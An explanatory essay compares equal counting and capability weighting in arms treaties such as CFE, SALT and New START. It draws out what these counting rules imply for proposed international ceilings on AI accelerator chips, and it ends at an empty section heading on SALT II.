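# Equal counting and capability weighting in arms treaties and AI compute limits

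## What a treaty counts and why the unit matters

An arms-control treaty that limits equipment sets a *ceiling*, the largest total each party may hold, and a *counting rule*, the clause that converts tanks, missiles or other equipment into a figure to compare with the ceiling. The counting rule defines a *category*, the class of equipment that counts, and fixes how much each item in it adds to the total. Two treaties with the same ceiling can permit very different forces if their counting rules differ.

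Under *equal counting*, every item in a category counts as one, whatever it can do. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) counted tanks this way, as the US–Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s did missile launchers. Under *capability weighting*, each item counts in proportion to an agreed measure of what it can do. Some treaties have used both methods. START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, counted each deployed missile with its launcher "as one unit" and separately capped each side's total throw-weight (the useful mass its missiles can deliver) at 3,600 metric tons, according to the treaty text reposted by the human-rights group Equipo Nizkor.

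People who want to limit AI chips now face the same choice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, contains a draft of such a treaty, led by the United States and China. The best Nvidia chips are much faster than the chips China makes. If each chip counts as one, equal numbers of chips would leave the two countries with unequal computing power. Counting chips by speed would require the two governments to agree on how to measure speed and to verify each other's figures.

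### The weighted total

Both rules are cases of one formula. Suppose the category contains several types of item. Write nᵢ for the number of items of type i that a party holds, and wᵢ for the *weight* of that type, which is the number by which the treaty multiplies each such item before adding everything up. The party's total is then

T = Σ wᵢnᵢ

where Σ means "add over all the types". The party complies as long as T is no larger than the ceiling. Equal counting sets every w to 1, so that T is simply the number of items.

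If two sides hold 1,000 chips each, they are equal by count. But if side A's chips rate 0.5 on some agreed scale and side B's rate 2, weighting the chips gives A a total of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 and B a total of 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. B then has four times A's total, although neither side's hardware has changed.

With a ceiling of 1,000, both sides are already at the limit under equal counting, and neither has to give up any chips. Under weighting, A may double its stock to 2,000 chips, while B must cut its stock to 500. A would probably argue for weighting and B for equal counting.

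Negotiators bargain over the ratio between weights (how many of A's chips equal one of B's) and the height of the ceiling. The size of the weights doesn't matter by itself, because doubling every weight and the ceiling leaves the permitted forces unchanged. An item outside the category has, in effect, a weight of zero, so equal counting is also a form of weighting, with only two values: 1 for items in the category and 0 for everything else.

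A treaty can limit several totals, each with its own category and weights. The US–Russian New START treaty of 2010 limits three. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department page on its counting rules, lists the limits as 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 warheads. In the warhead total, a missile's weight is the number of warheads it actually carries, and a heavy bomber's weight is 1.

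### Three tests of a counting rule

A counting rule can go wrong if its total doesn't track what the parties care about, if the other side can't check that total, or if the rule encourages both sides to build the wrong things. New START's rule for counting bombers looks absurd on the first point but much less so on the other two.

A B-52 bomber can carry 20 nuclear weapons at once (14 cruise missiles and six gravity bombs), according to The Hindu, but the treaty counts them as one. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads and would count as having 1,650, while Russia had about 2,600 and would count as having 1,740. The official totals therefore left out roughly a fifth of the American warheads and a third of the Russian ones, and understated the gap between the two countries as about 90 warheads instead of about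 500.

Verification explains much of this. The Federation of American Scientists reported that American negotiators wanted to count the actual weapons, and that Russia refused because this would have brought inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Satellites can count bombers, but they cannot see how many weapons are in a bunker, a limit that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation acknowledged while defending the treaty. Each side could confirm a count of one weapon per bomber from what the other was willing to show.

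The rule also strongly encourages the parties to favour bombers. A side with room for one more warhead under the ceiling of 1,550 could use it for a single extra warhead on a missile, or for a bomber able to carry 20, although each new bomber also uses up a place under the ceiling of 700. This incentive was partly deliberate. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, pointed out that START I had also given bombers a discount, and that US policy had favoured them for some 40 years in the belief that they were the least destabilising part of a nuclear force. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and its crew can turn back, which makes it a poor weapon for a surprise first strike. The accuracy of a counting rule depends on what the parties want it to measure, so if they care more about surprise attack than about the number of warheads,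 a low weight for bombers is defensible and the complaint that the total fails to track anything is much weaker.

The chip example shows the incentive more plainly. Suppose side A, at its ceiling under equal counting, replaces all its 0.5-rated chips with 2-rated ones. Its computing power quadruples while its count stays at 1,000. Under weighting, A would have to retire four old chips for every new one, so its rated total would not rise. Its engineers would then have reason to improve whatever the rating leaves out.

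### Accelerators and why compute is a candidate

An *accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic used in training and running AI models. Engineers usually state its speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations it performs each second. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

FLOP, without the "per second", is an amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP/s, which is a rate. A thousand H100s running at full speed for 10 million seconds (about 116 days) would perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, though real training runs take longer because they fall short of full speed. A limit in FLOP restricts an activity by capping the size of a training run, whereas a limit in FLOP/s restricts equipment, as a limit on throw-weight does, and so is easier to compare with limits on tanks and launchers.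 *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set numerical thresholds, all stated in operations or H100s, and none simply counts chips regardless of type.

The case for limiting compute depends on chips being a physical bottleneck. AI systems improve through more computing and better algorithms, but algorithms are hard to inspect and easy to copy. Scher and colleagues argue that accelerator chips are expensive and specialised, and that a developer at the frontier needs thousands of them. Few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

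Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than data centres, even though data centres are large buildings. A group of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, which they think a determined state could hide, and several such groups in different places might train a model together. Most data centres also have nothing to do with AI, and more than 80 per cent of the industry's electricity goes to other work. Inspectors who visited every large data centre would find no accelerators in most of them, and would annoy governments that keep classified networks in some.

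Governments already restrict compute, though so far by controlling sales. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), the Trump administration issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The rule also requires export licences for advanced chips in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. It is one country's restriction on another and sets no total that both must respect. The meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi later that week did not produce such a total either, judging by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described an understanding about keeping people involved in military decisions, and he expected competition over AI to go on as before.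 A US–China ceiling on accelerators is still only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

Scher and colleagues consider operations per second the most relevant single property of a chip, ahead of others such as its memory. A total in FLOP/s seems a reasonable starting point, but the link between chips and AI capability changes over time. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later, so a fixed ceiling on chips would permit increasingly capable AI.

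How often a compute ceiling needs lowering depends on the treaty's purpose. A ceiling meant to hold AI below some danger level needs regular lowering as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect" in which whoever has the most compute will tend to keep the most capable systems, as long as better algorithms spread to everyone. So a treaty meant to keep two countries roughly level could go longer without revising its ceiling, provided neither country keeps a large algorithmic advance to itself.

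### Deciding what belongs in the category

Under equal counting, negotiators do not have to agree on weights, but they still have to agree on which items count. That decision can matter as much, because anything left out has a weight of zero. New START, for example, limits launchers and the missiles inside them. New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* pointed out that a missile kept outside any launcher apparently falls under neither limit, so each side may own as many spare missiles as it likes.

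AI chips are harder to identify than missiles because, as Scher and colleagues admit, no clear line separates them from other chips. Their draft defines accelerators as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", extends the definition to other hardware that owners could repurpose, and leaves the precise wording to an annex. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists some of the difficult cases: older accelerators, high-end gaming cards, and general-purpose processors with powerful AI modules built in. It estimates that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s.

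If the category includes gaming cards, equal counting treats those 100 cards the same as 100 H100s, which overstates their computing power by a factor of three. If the category excludes them, the total omits computing power equal to that of 33 H100s. Weighting would count them as 33 H100s. It also needs a boundary, so that inspectors don't have to count laptops, but the boundary can be set among chips so weak that a mistake about any one of them hardly changes the total.

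A treaty that counts chips must define what one chip is. The sealed component sold as a chip, known as a *package*, may hold several pieces of silicon, called dies. Counting packages can therefore give a different total from counting dies in the same warehouse, and it rewards manufacturers for putting more silicon into each package.

Scher and Thiergart define the category of chips to be counted using the criteria in US export controls, which identify advanced chips by total performance, by performance relative to size, or by whether the maker markets them for data centres. American officials have already had to revise those criteria once. Two of the three require measuring a chip's speed, which equal counting was supposed to make unnecessary. The measurement can be rougher than a weight would need, because it only has to show whether a chip is above or below a threshold. Near the threshold,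 though, a slight difference in speed determines whether a chip adds a full unit to the total or nothing, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to design chips that fall just below it.

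## Equal counting in the CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe counted a vehicle as a tank only if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and met a few other conditions. Each tank added one to its owner's total, whether it dated from the Second World War or had entered service that year. The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the treaty, which covered their territory from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains.

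### From a vehicle to a total

The treaty text, reposted by the Federation of American Scientists, limits five categories of equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It first describes a battle tank by its role, as an armoured vehicle with heavy firepower, high cross-country mobility and strong protection, whose main job is not to carry troops. It then sets measurable criteria: the vehicle must run on tracks, weigh at least 16.5 metric tonnes unladen, and have a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can turn through a full circle. The unladen weight excludes crew, fuel, ammunition and removable reactive armour, so a state couldn't get a vehicle under the weight threshold by emptying it or unbolting its extra protection.

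President George H. W. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991) and a State Department commentary. The commentary explains that the definition of a tank describes its role first because a future vehicle might do a tank's work with a gun smaller than 75 millimetres but more capable. The parties could then agree to count that vehicle. The definition also covers future wheeled vehicles that meet the other tests, because the negotiators had agreed that the Centauro, a wheeled vehicle Italy was developing, should count as a tank.

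The weight test excluded some vehicles that armies called tanks. The treaty counted the Soviet PT-76, an amphibious light tank of about 14 tonnes, as an armoured combat vehicle.

Every vehicle inside the treaty area that met the definition counted as one, unless it fell under one of seven exceptions. These included vehicles still in manufacture, museum pieces, research vehicles, and equipment awaiting export or disposal. According to the State Department commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, a state that claimed an exception had to prove it, and the number it claimed had to fit its normal practice. A state that had always kept about 50 tanks for research could not suddenly declare 500.

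The treaty sets several ceilings on the resulting totals, including one for each group of states (the NATO members or the Warsaw Pact members) and one for any single state. The table compares these ceilings with the holdings that the two groups declared when they signed, as given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*.

| Category | Ceiling per group | Sublimit on active units | Ceiling for one state | NATO, Nov. 1990 | Warsaw Pact, Nov. 1990 |
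|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | none | 5,150 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | none | 1,500 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

A group that wanted to keep the full 20,000 tanks had to hold at least 3,500 of them in fenced storage sites with no more than three gates. Apart from a few out for maintenance, it could remove them only after 42 days' notice, and never more than 550 at a time. A stored tank therefore counted as one towards the ceiling of 20,000 but not towards the sublimit of 16,500. This distinguished tanks by how soon they could fight, but not by quality.

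Each tank counted as one under the treaty, although the tanks varied widely in quality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) reproduces the list of types attached to the treaty. The Soviet tanks on it range from the T-34, used in the Second World War, to the T-80, and the American tanks include the M-47 of the early 1950s and the M-1 Abrams. The last wartime version of the T-34 weighed about 32 tonnes and had an 85-millimetre gun and a 500-horsepower engine. The M1A1 version of the Abrams weighed about 57 tonnes and had a 120-millimetre gun and a 1,500-horsepower engine, which gave it roughly 1.7 times as much power per tonne.

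### What the rule left states free to do

A state above its limit could choose which tanks to give up, so it had an incentive to choose its worst. A history of the reductions, reposted by the Federation of American Scientists, records that the United States destroyed 632 tanks in Italy and seven in Germany, all of them M-47s. A state could also salvage parts other than the turret from the tanks it scrapped, according to the State Department commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*.

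A state at its limit could buy a new tank for each old one it retired. It had to notify the other parties of any new type and supply photographs, the calibre of the gun and the unladen weight, but the treaty set no limit on how good the new tank could be. A state could replace tanks in storage in the same way. It could not keep the old tanks as a large uncounted reserve, because the exception for equipment awaiting disposal covered only 250 items or 1 per cent of its holdings, whichever was larger, and no more than 200 of them could be tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery.

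Upgrading an existing tank was even simpler, because all versions of a listed type counted equally. The original M-1 had a 105-millimetre gun and the M1A1 had a 120-millimetre gun, but the list has a single entry for both.

NATO's members also met one country's obligations by scrapping another country's old tanks, a practice they called "cascading". The treaty let a state transfer its duty to destroy tanks to an ally, provided that the ally took on a matching increase in its own holdings or its own duty to destroy. Suppose a donor is 200 tanks over its limit and its ally is exactly at its own limit. The donor sends 200 tanks to the ally, which then scraps its 200 oldest. The alliance's count falls by 200, just as it would have if the donor had scrapped its own tanks, but the alliance keeps 200 better tanks and loses 200 worse ones. If the old tanks rate 0.5 and the newer ones 1, a weighted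 total would have fallen by only 100, and the ally would have had to scrap 400 old tanks to make the full cut.

NATO transferred 2,450 tanks in this way, along with 1,274 armoured combat vehicles and 482 pieces of artillery. According to the history of the reductions, the motives were to avoid the cost of destruction and to modernise and standardise the alliance's equipment. The United States supplied 1,994 of the tanks, Germany 287 and the Netherlands 169. Turkey received 1,017 and Greece 840, and the rest went to Spain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal.

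Turkey had 2,608 tanks in November 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That was 400 fewer than when the treaty took effect in 1992, despite the 1,017 tanks it had received. If the deliveries all fell within those years, about 1,400 other Turkish tanks must have left the count. Turkey may not have scrapped all of them, because the south-east of the country lies outside the treaty area.

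States nevertheless destroyed a great deal of equipment. The former Warsaw Pact countries had destroyed 4,409 tanks by June 1994, according to Hansard (1994). The parties had reduced more than 58,000 items of all kinds by May 1996, according to another page from the Federation of American Scientists, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, puts the eventual number destroyed at more than 70,000. NATO's tank holdings fell by 9,941 to 14,156 between 1992 and November 1995, but some of those tanks survived elsewhere. For example, American holdings in the area fell by 3,909. The United States transferred or destroyed about 1,300 fewer than that, and presumably took the rest home.

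### Why tanks had no weights

The State Department's commentary on the definitions does not explain why tanks are left unweighted, but the terms of the treaty and the arguments that preceded it suggest some reasons.

Inspectors can identify a vehicle as a tank much more easily than they can judge the thickness of its armour or the quality of its sights. The treaty relied heavily on outward appearance, requiring each state to supply photographs of each type from the side, top and front, but not of versions that looked much the same from outside. This reliance on appearance is a good argument against giving each version its own weight, but a weaker one against giving each type a weight, because states already had to report their tanks by type. Inspectors who could tell a T-55 from a T-80 could have applied a different weight to each, as long as all the states accepted that an upgraded T-55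 would keep the weight of an old one.

Agreeing on the weights would have been harder than checking them. *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* counts 24 types of tank, which would have needed 23 ratios, since only the ratios between weights matter. The five categories together contained more than 240 types and would have needed about 235 ratios. Any change in a ratio would have helped some of the 22 states and hurt others. The parties exchanged data on the gun calibre and unladen weight of tanks, but these would not have settled the argument, because the State Department expected that a smaller gun might be better. Western analysts had formulas for adding unlike weapons together, such as division-equivalent scores, but the Warsaw Pact had never agreed to them.

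The negotiators struggled to agree even on which items to count. As the Federation of American Scientists recounts, NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions. The Warsaw Pact wanted to count by mission, which would have left out its defensive interceptors and the combat aircraft it used as trainers. The Soviet Union had also reassigned 500 land-based aircraft to its navy and argued that these were outside the treaty. NATO's negotiators replied that naval insignia on a fighter were little evidence that it wouldn't attack. As late as September 1990, two months before the signing, US Secretary of State James Baker suggested that the treaty might have to leave aircraft out. The two sides eventually set the ceiling at 6,800 aircraft per group and moved land-based naval aircraft into a separate declaration with a limit of 430. Since they nearly lost a whole category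 over whether some aircraft should count as one or zero, they probably could not have agreed on a table of 240 weights.

A plain count also suited the treaty's purpose. The preamble commits the parties to a balance of forces at lower levels, to ending disparities, and, as a high priority, to removing the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives. The White House told the Senate that the reductions would end a Soviet numerical advantage that had lasted more than 40 years, and a count measures such an advantage directly. It is a poorer measure of the capability for surprise attack, which also depends on where the tanks are, how soon they can move and how good they are. Separate limits covered location and readiness, but none covered quality. In a central zone that included Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, each group could have only 7,500 tanks in active units. Koulik and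 Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, explain that the zones were meant to stop either alliance massing equipment near the border between them.

NATO had a further reason not to ask for a weighting, because any credit for better tanks would have weakened its case for uneven cuts. Equal counting required the Warsaw Pact to give up 13,191 tanks and NATO 5,949. The Warsaw Pact had 8,100 more tanks than NATO, or 32 per cent more, so the weighted totals would have been equal if the average NATO tank had rated 32 per cent higher than the average Warsaw Pact tank.

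### Sublimits as a coarse form of weighting

The negotiators did take account of quality among armoured combat vehicles, which they divided into three kinds. An armoured personnel carrier carries an infantry squad and usually has a weapon of less than 20 millimetres. An armoured infantry fighting vehicle also carries a squad but has a cannon of at least 20 millimetres. A heavy armament combat vehicle has a gun of at least 75 millimetres, like a tank, and weighs at least 6 tonnes, but does not meet the definition of a tank. If p, f and h are the numbers of each that a group holds, the limits are

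p + f + h ≤ 30,000

f + h ≤ 18,000

h ≤ 1,500

Each limit applies to a weighted total in which every weight is one or zero. A personnel carrier counts toward one limit, an infantry fighting vehicle toward two and a heavy armament vehicle toward all three. A group that fills its ceiling of 30,000 must therefore have at least 12,000 personnel carriers. The State Department commentary reposted by the Federation of American Scientists says that these sublimits were meant to reduce the offensive potential of mechanised formations. They limit capability without requiring agreement on how many personnel carriers equal one fighting vehicle.

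The method is coarse because the rate at which a group can swap one vehicle type for another changes abruptly. Until a group has 18,000 of the better-armed vehicles, it can replace personnel carriers with infantry fighting vehicles one for one. Once it reaches 18,000, it cannot add another fighting vehicle however many personnel carriers it gives up. True weighting would keep the rate constant, for example at two carriers for each fighting vehicle.

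Small physical changes could also move a vehicle from one class to another. The treaty listed the YPR-765 as a personnel carrier and the same vehicle with a 25-millimetre cannon as an infantry fighting vehicle. The MT-LB, a lightly armoured multi-purpose vehicle, counted as a personnel carrier, but it no longer counted at all if its owner removed the left-hand seats and welded the ammunition racks in place at six or more points, so that it could not carry a squad.

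A sublimit on tanks with guns of 120 millimetres or more would have needed one boundary instead of 23 ratios, and the parties were already exchanging figures for calibre. But even this coarse weighting would have put the Soviet Union at a heavy disadvantage, because its T-64, T-72 and T-80 all had 125-millimetre guns when many NATO tanks still had 105-millimetre ones.

### How much the distortion mattered

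SETA (2024), a Turkish policy institute, argues that the treaty effectively limited the number of weapons but never their lethality, because the parties gave priority to more capable ones. It adds that the parties moved equipment to places where exemptions applied. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE* (2023), by contrast, credits the equal limits with eliminating the overwhelming numerical advantage that the Soviet Union had in 1990.

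A rough calculation suggests that these claims are compatible. Suppose that every tank the two sides had to give up rated 0.5 and every tank they could keep rated 1. The Warsaw Pact's required cut was then 40 per cent by count but only about 25 per cent by capability, so counting tanks greatly overstates the capability it lost. The treaty's effect on the balance between the two sides depends much less on the counting rule. The Warsaw Pact's lead over NATO falls from 32 per cent to 4 per cent by count, and from 20 per cent to the same 4 per cent by capability. This assumes that the tanks the two sides kept were about equally good. If NATO's were better, the treaty left NATO ahead, and its members were unlikely to object to that.

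Replacing old tanks with new ones could have undone some of this later, but a state gains most from that when it is at its ceiling, and by November 1995 NATO was almost 6,000 tanks below its own. The Warsaw Pact had ceased to exist as a military alliance in March 1991, before the treaty took effect. According to *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry on the agreement, the treaty's main effect was to impose steep cuts on Soviet forces, which would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. Europe was therefore an easy test of equal counting, because two rivals still competing hard would have had far more reason to exploit the freedom it gave them.

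The distortion probably mattered more between neighbours than between the alliances. Simonet's *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (2025) lists regional surprise attacks among the dangers the treaty was meant to reduce. Yet about three-quarters of the tanks that NATO cascaded went to Greece and Turkey, two allies with a long-running dispute. When a member of the House of Lords asked what limits applied to these transfers of offensive weapons, the British government answered that they had to fit within the CFE Treaty (Hansard, 1993). The treaty limited how many tanks each country could have, but either could become considerably stronger without exceeding its limit.

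## Launcher counting in SALT

The CFE Treaty took effect after the rivals it covered had largely stopped competing. Equal counting had faced a harder test in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department history, records that the Soviet Union was then deploying about 200 long-range land-based missiles a year. The United States had added none since 1967, but it was fitting its existing missiles with more warheads.

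The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One restricted missile defences, and the other, a five-year Interim Agreement, limited the launchers of offensive missiles. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a ballistic missile. Each launcher counted the same, whatever missile it held.

### What the Interim Agreement froze

The text of the agreement, reposted by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both sides from starting fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972 but let them finish those already under construction. Each side's ceiling was therefore the number it had built or was building, and the text gives no figure for it. A protocol gave figures for submarines. The table combines these with the land-based totals in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement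 Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), where the Soviet total is an American estimate.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Both together | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine launchers, highest level allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Missile submarines, highest number allowed | 44 | 62 |

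To go above its starting number of submarine missile tubes, a side had to retire one older launcher for each new tube, even though a missile in a submarine at sea is much harder to find and destroy than one in an old silo. The United States could exchange 54 old ICBM launchers for 54 new tubes and still have 1,710 launchers. As with tanks, a side gained by giving up its worst equipment.

The agreement did take some account of missile size. Neither side could convert a launcher for a light or older missile into one for a modern heavy missile. The rule was aimed at the SS-9, then the largest missile in the Soviet force. The parties also agreed not to increase their silos' dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. But they could not agree on what a heavy missile was. The American delegation stated for the record that it would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than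 that of the largest existing light one, and that it expected the Soviet side to take this into account.

Bombers, in which the United States led, were outside the agreement, and so were mobile ICBMs. Warheads had no limit at all.

### Why the negotiators chose silos and submarine tubes

Under SALT, each side was to check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellite photography, without inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Silos are easy to count this way because they take a long time to dig and don't move. Missile submarines do move, but each side could count them when they left the construction hall for fitting out and when they returned to base. The American delegation stressed that the ban on concealment covered the places where submarines were fitted out and berthed.

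The United States wanted to ban mobile launchers because they are much harder to count from above. The Soviet Union refused, arguing that neither side had any to freeze. The Americans withdrew the proposal but declared that deploying mobile launchers would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

Satellites can measure the width of a silo, so the limit on silo dimensions gave each side a rough check on the size of the missile inside, although satellites cannot see how many warheads are under its nose cone.

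### How MIRVs separated launchers from destructive capacity

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. After the main rocket burns out, the last stage turns to aim each warhead before releasing it.

The American Minuteman II carried one warhead. The Soviet SS-18, which replaced the SS-9 during the 1970s, could carry ten. A force of 100 SS-18s could therefore carry 1,000 warheads, compared with 100 for the same number of Minuteman IIs, although each force counted as 100 launchers. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union to replace the SS-9 with the SS-18 because it permitted modernisation as long as the new missile went into an existing silo for heavy missiles.

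The difference matters most for a surprise attack. An attacker that aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, to allow for misses, needs 2,000 warheads. That would take 2,000 Minuteman IIs, more missiles than the whole American force on land and at sea, but only 200 SS-18s. The attacker would use up two Minuteman IIs for every missile it destroyed, whereas each SS-18 would destroy five. The Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, describes American officials' fear that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles might wipe out the land-based Minuteman force.

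Warhead totals grew quickly under the launcher ceilings. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, cites a June 1972 letter in which Alexander Haig, a White House official, explained the agreement to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig put the American total at about 5,900 warheads on 1,710 missiles and the Soviet total at 3,700 warheads. That is about 3.5 warheads per American launcher and 1.6 per Soviet launcher. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs without needing more silos.

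In some projections, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. These projections look too high on Kieninger's own figures. A force that started with roughly one warhead on each of 1,600 missiles and gained 500 a year from 1974 would have reached about 7,000 by 1985, which is still more than four times as many warheads on the same number of launchers.

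The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, before the talks opened, because they were a cheap way to add firepower and could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The counting rule therefore did not lead to their invention, but the agreement made them more attractive by closing off the main alternative, building more launchers. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were content with that because they expected to win a competition in technology. According to Kieninger, they misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would catch up.

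### The dispute over the 1972 numbers

The Soviet Union had 38 per cent more launchers than the United States under the agreement, and its missiles were larger. William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, objected to both in his Senate testimony, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (1972). He said the two sides had about the same number of ICBM launchers when the talks began. A freeze then would have kept some American advantage, but in the agreement the United States formally approved a Soviet lead in both launchers and throw-weight. He thought other governments would read this as acceptance of weakness.

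Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat with a close interest in military affairs, made the same complaint about size. He claimed that the agreements froze the United States at a 4-to-1 disadvantage in total missile payload, according to a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. He also predicted that the agreements would speed up technological competition.

The administration's defenders pointed to the American lead in warheads, bombers, overseas bases and technology. Kissinger told senators that the lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement did, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The freeze also stopped a Soviet building programme, whereas the United States was not adding launchers. The administration projected that without an agreement the Soviet Union would build another 1,000 ICBMs in five years. Van Cleave replied that officials had spent years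 predicting that this construction would soon level off. The projection assumed that the recent rate of 200 a year would continue for five years, which was possible but far from certain.

The defenders also had a good point about verification. Each side could check the other's launcher total without sending inspectors onto its territory, but neither could have checked the American lead in warheads that way. Still, a ceiling that only one side has to worry about is hard to explain to voters. Marshall Wright, a deputy assistant secretary who dealt with Congress, warned the day before the signing that this defence would fail with 95 per cent of Americans. They would ask why the country didn't have a missile programme if it needed one.

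Jackson responded with an amendment to Congress's resolution approving the agreement. It called for any future treaty not to hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The administration supported the amendment, according to an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), and the Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 in September.

Equal numbers of launchers would not have met Jackson's own complaint about payload. If the Soviet advantage was 4 to 1 in total payload and 1.38 to 1 in launchers, the average Soviet missile carried about 2.9 times as much as the average American one. With equal numbers of launchers, the Soviet advantage in total payload would still have been about 2.9 to 1. Jackson seems to have known this. In remarks collected by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), he called for "equal numbers of launchers taking account of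 throw weight differentials", but he did not say how a treaty should take account of them.

James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defence in 1973, took the objection further. He argued that equal numbers of launchers or warheads would not protect the Minuteman force, and that the two sides needed roughly equal throw-weight. He was scornful of the American lead in MIRVs because the warheads on the Poseidon submarine missile were too small and inaccurate to destroy a hardened silo. This is a serious weakness in the defenders' case, because adding up warheads is also a form of equal counting, in which a small Poseidon warhead has the same value as a large one on an SS-18.

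Not all of Schlesinger's colleagues shared his alarm about the gap in payload. The Department of Defense history reports that, just before the second round of talks in 1972, the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a successful strike on Minuteman extremely unlikely. The Air Force thought the danger greatly exaggerated. Staff at the National Security Council noted that American submarines could retaliate whatever happened to the silos.

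### Vladivostok: equal totals and a sublimit on MIRVs

Before the second round, American officials had decided to seek an equal total of ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers for both sides, with each side choosing its own mix. They considered setting the total at the American level of about 2,200, the Soviet level of about 2,500, or about 1,500. Kissinger expected the Soviet level to be the easiest to negotiate, because the American level would require cuts that he doubted the Soviet Union would accept.

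In August 1974 he suggested a different bargain to Schlesinger, in which the Soviet Union would have more launchers in total and the United States more launchers with MIRVs. Schlesinger rejected it. When President Ford met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev at Vladivostok that November, they agreed on an equal limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, of which no more than 1,320 could be MIRVed systems.

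The total of 2,400 provided the equality Jackson wanted and was close enough to the Soviet level that little reduction was needed. It also included bombers, a category in which the United States was ahead. The sublimit of 1,320 treated MIRVs as the CFE Treaty later treated infantry fighting vehicles, and it meant the negotiators did not have to decide how many single-warhead missiles equalled one MIRVed missile.

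Launchers still counted equally within the sublimit, though. A Minuteman III with three warheads filled one of the 1,320 places, as did an SS-18 with ten. A side that filled every place with Minuteman IIIs would have 3,960 warheads, while one that used only SS-18s would have 13,200.

Turning the Vladivostok figures into a treaty took more than four years. Much of the difficulty was in deciding which weapons to count. The two sides disagreed about whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, was a heavy bomber and about how to treat cruise missiles. They also had to agree on how to verify the new sublimit. The Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) lists a protocol on verifying MIRVs.

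### SALT II: more sublimits and a cap on each missile

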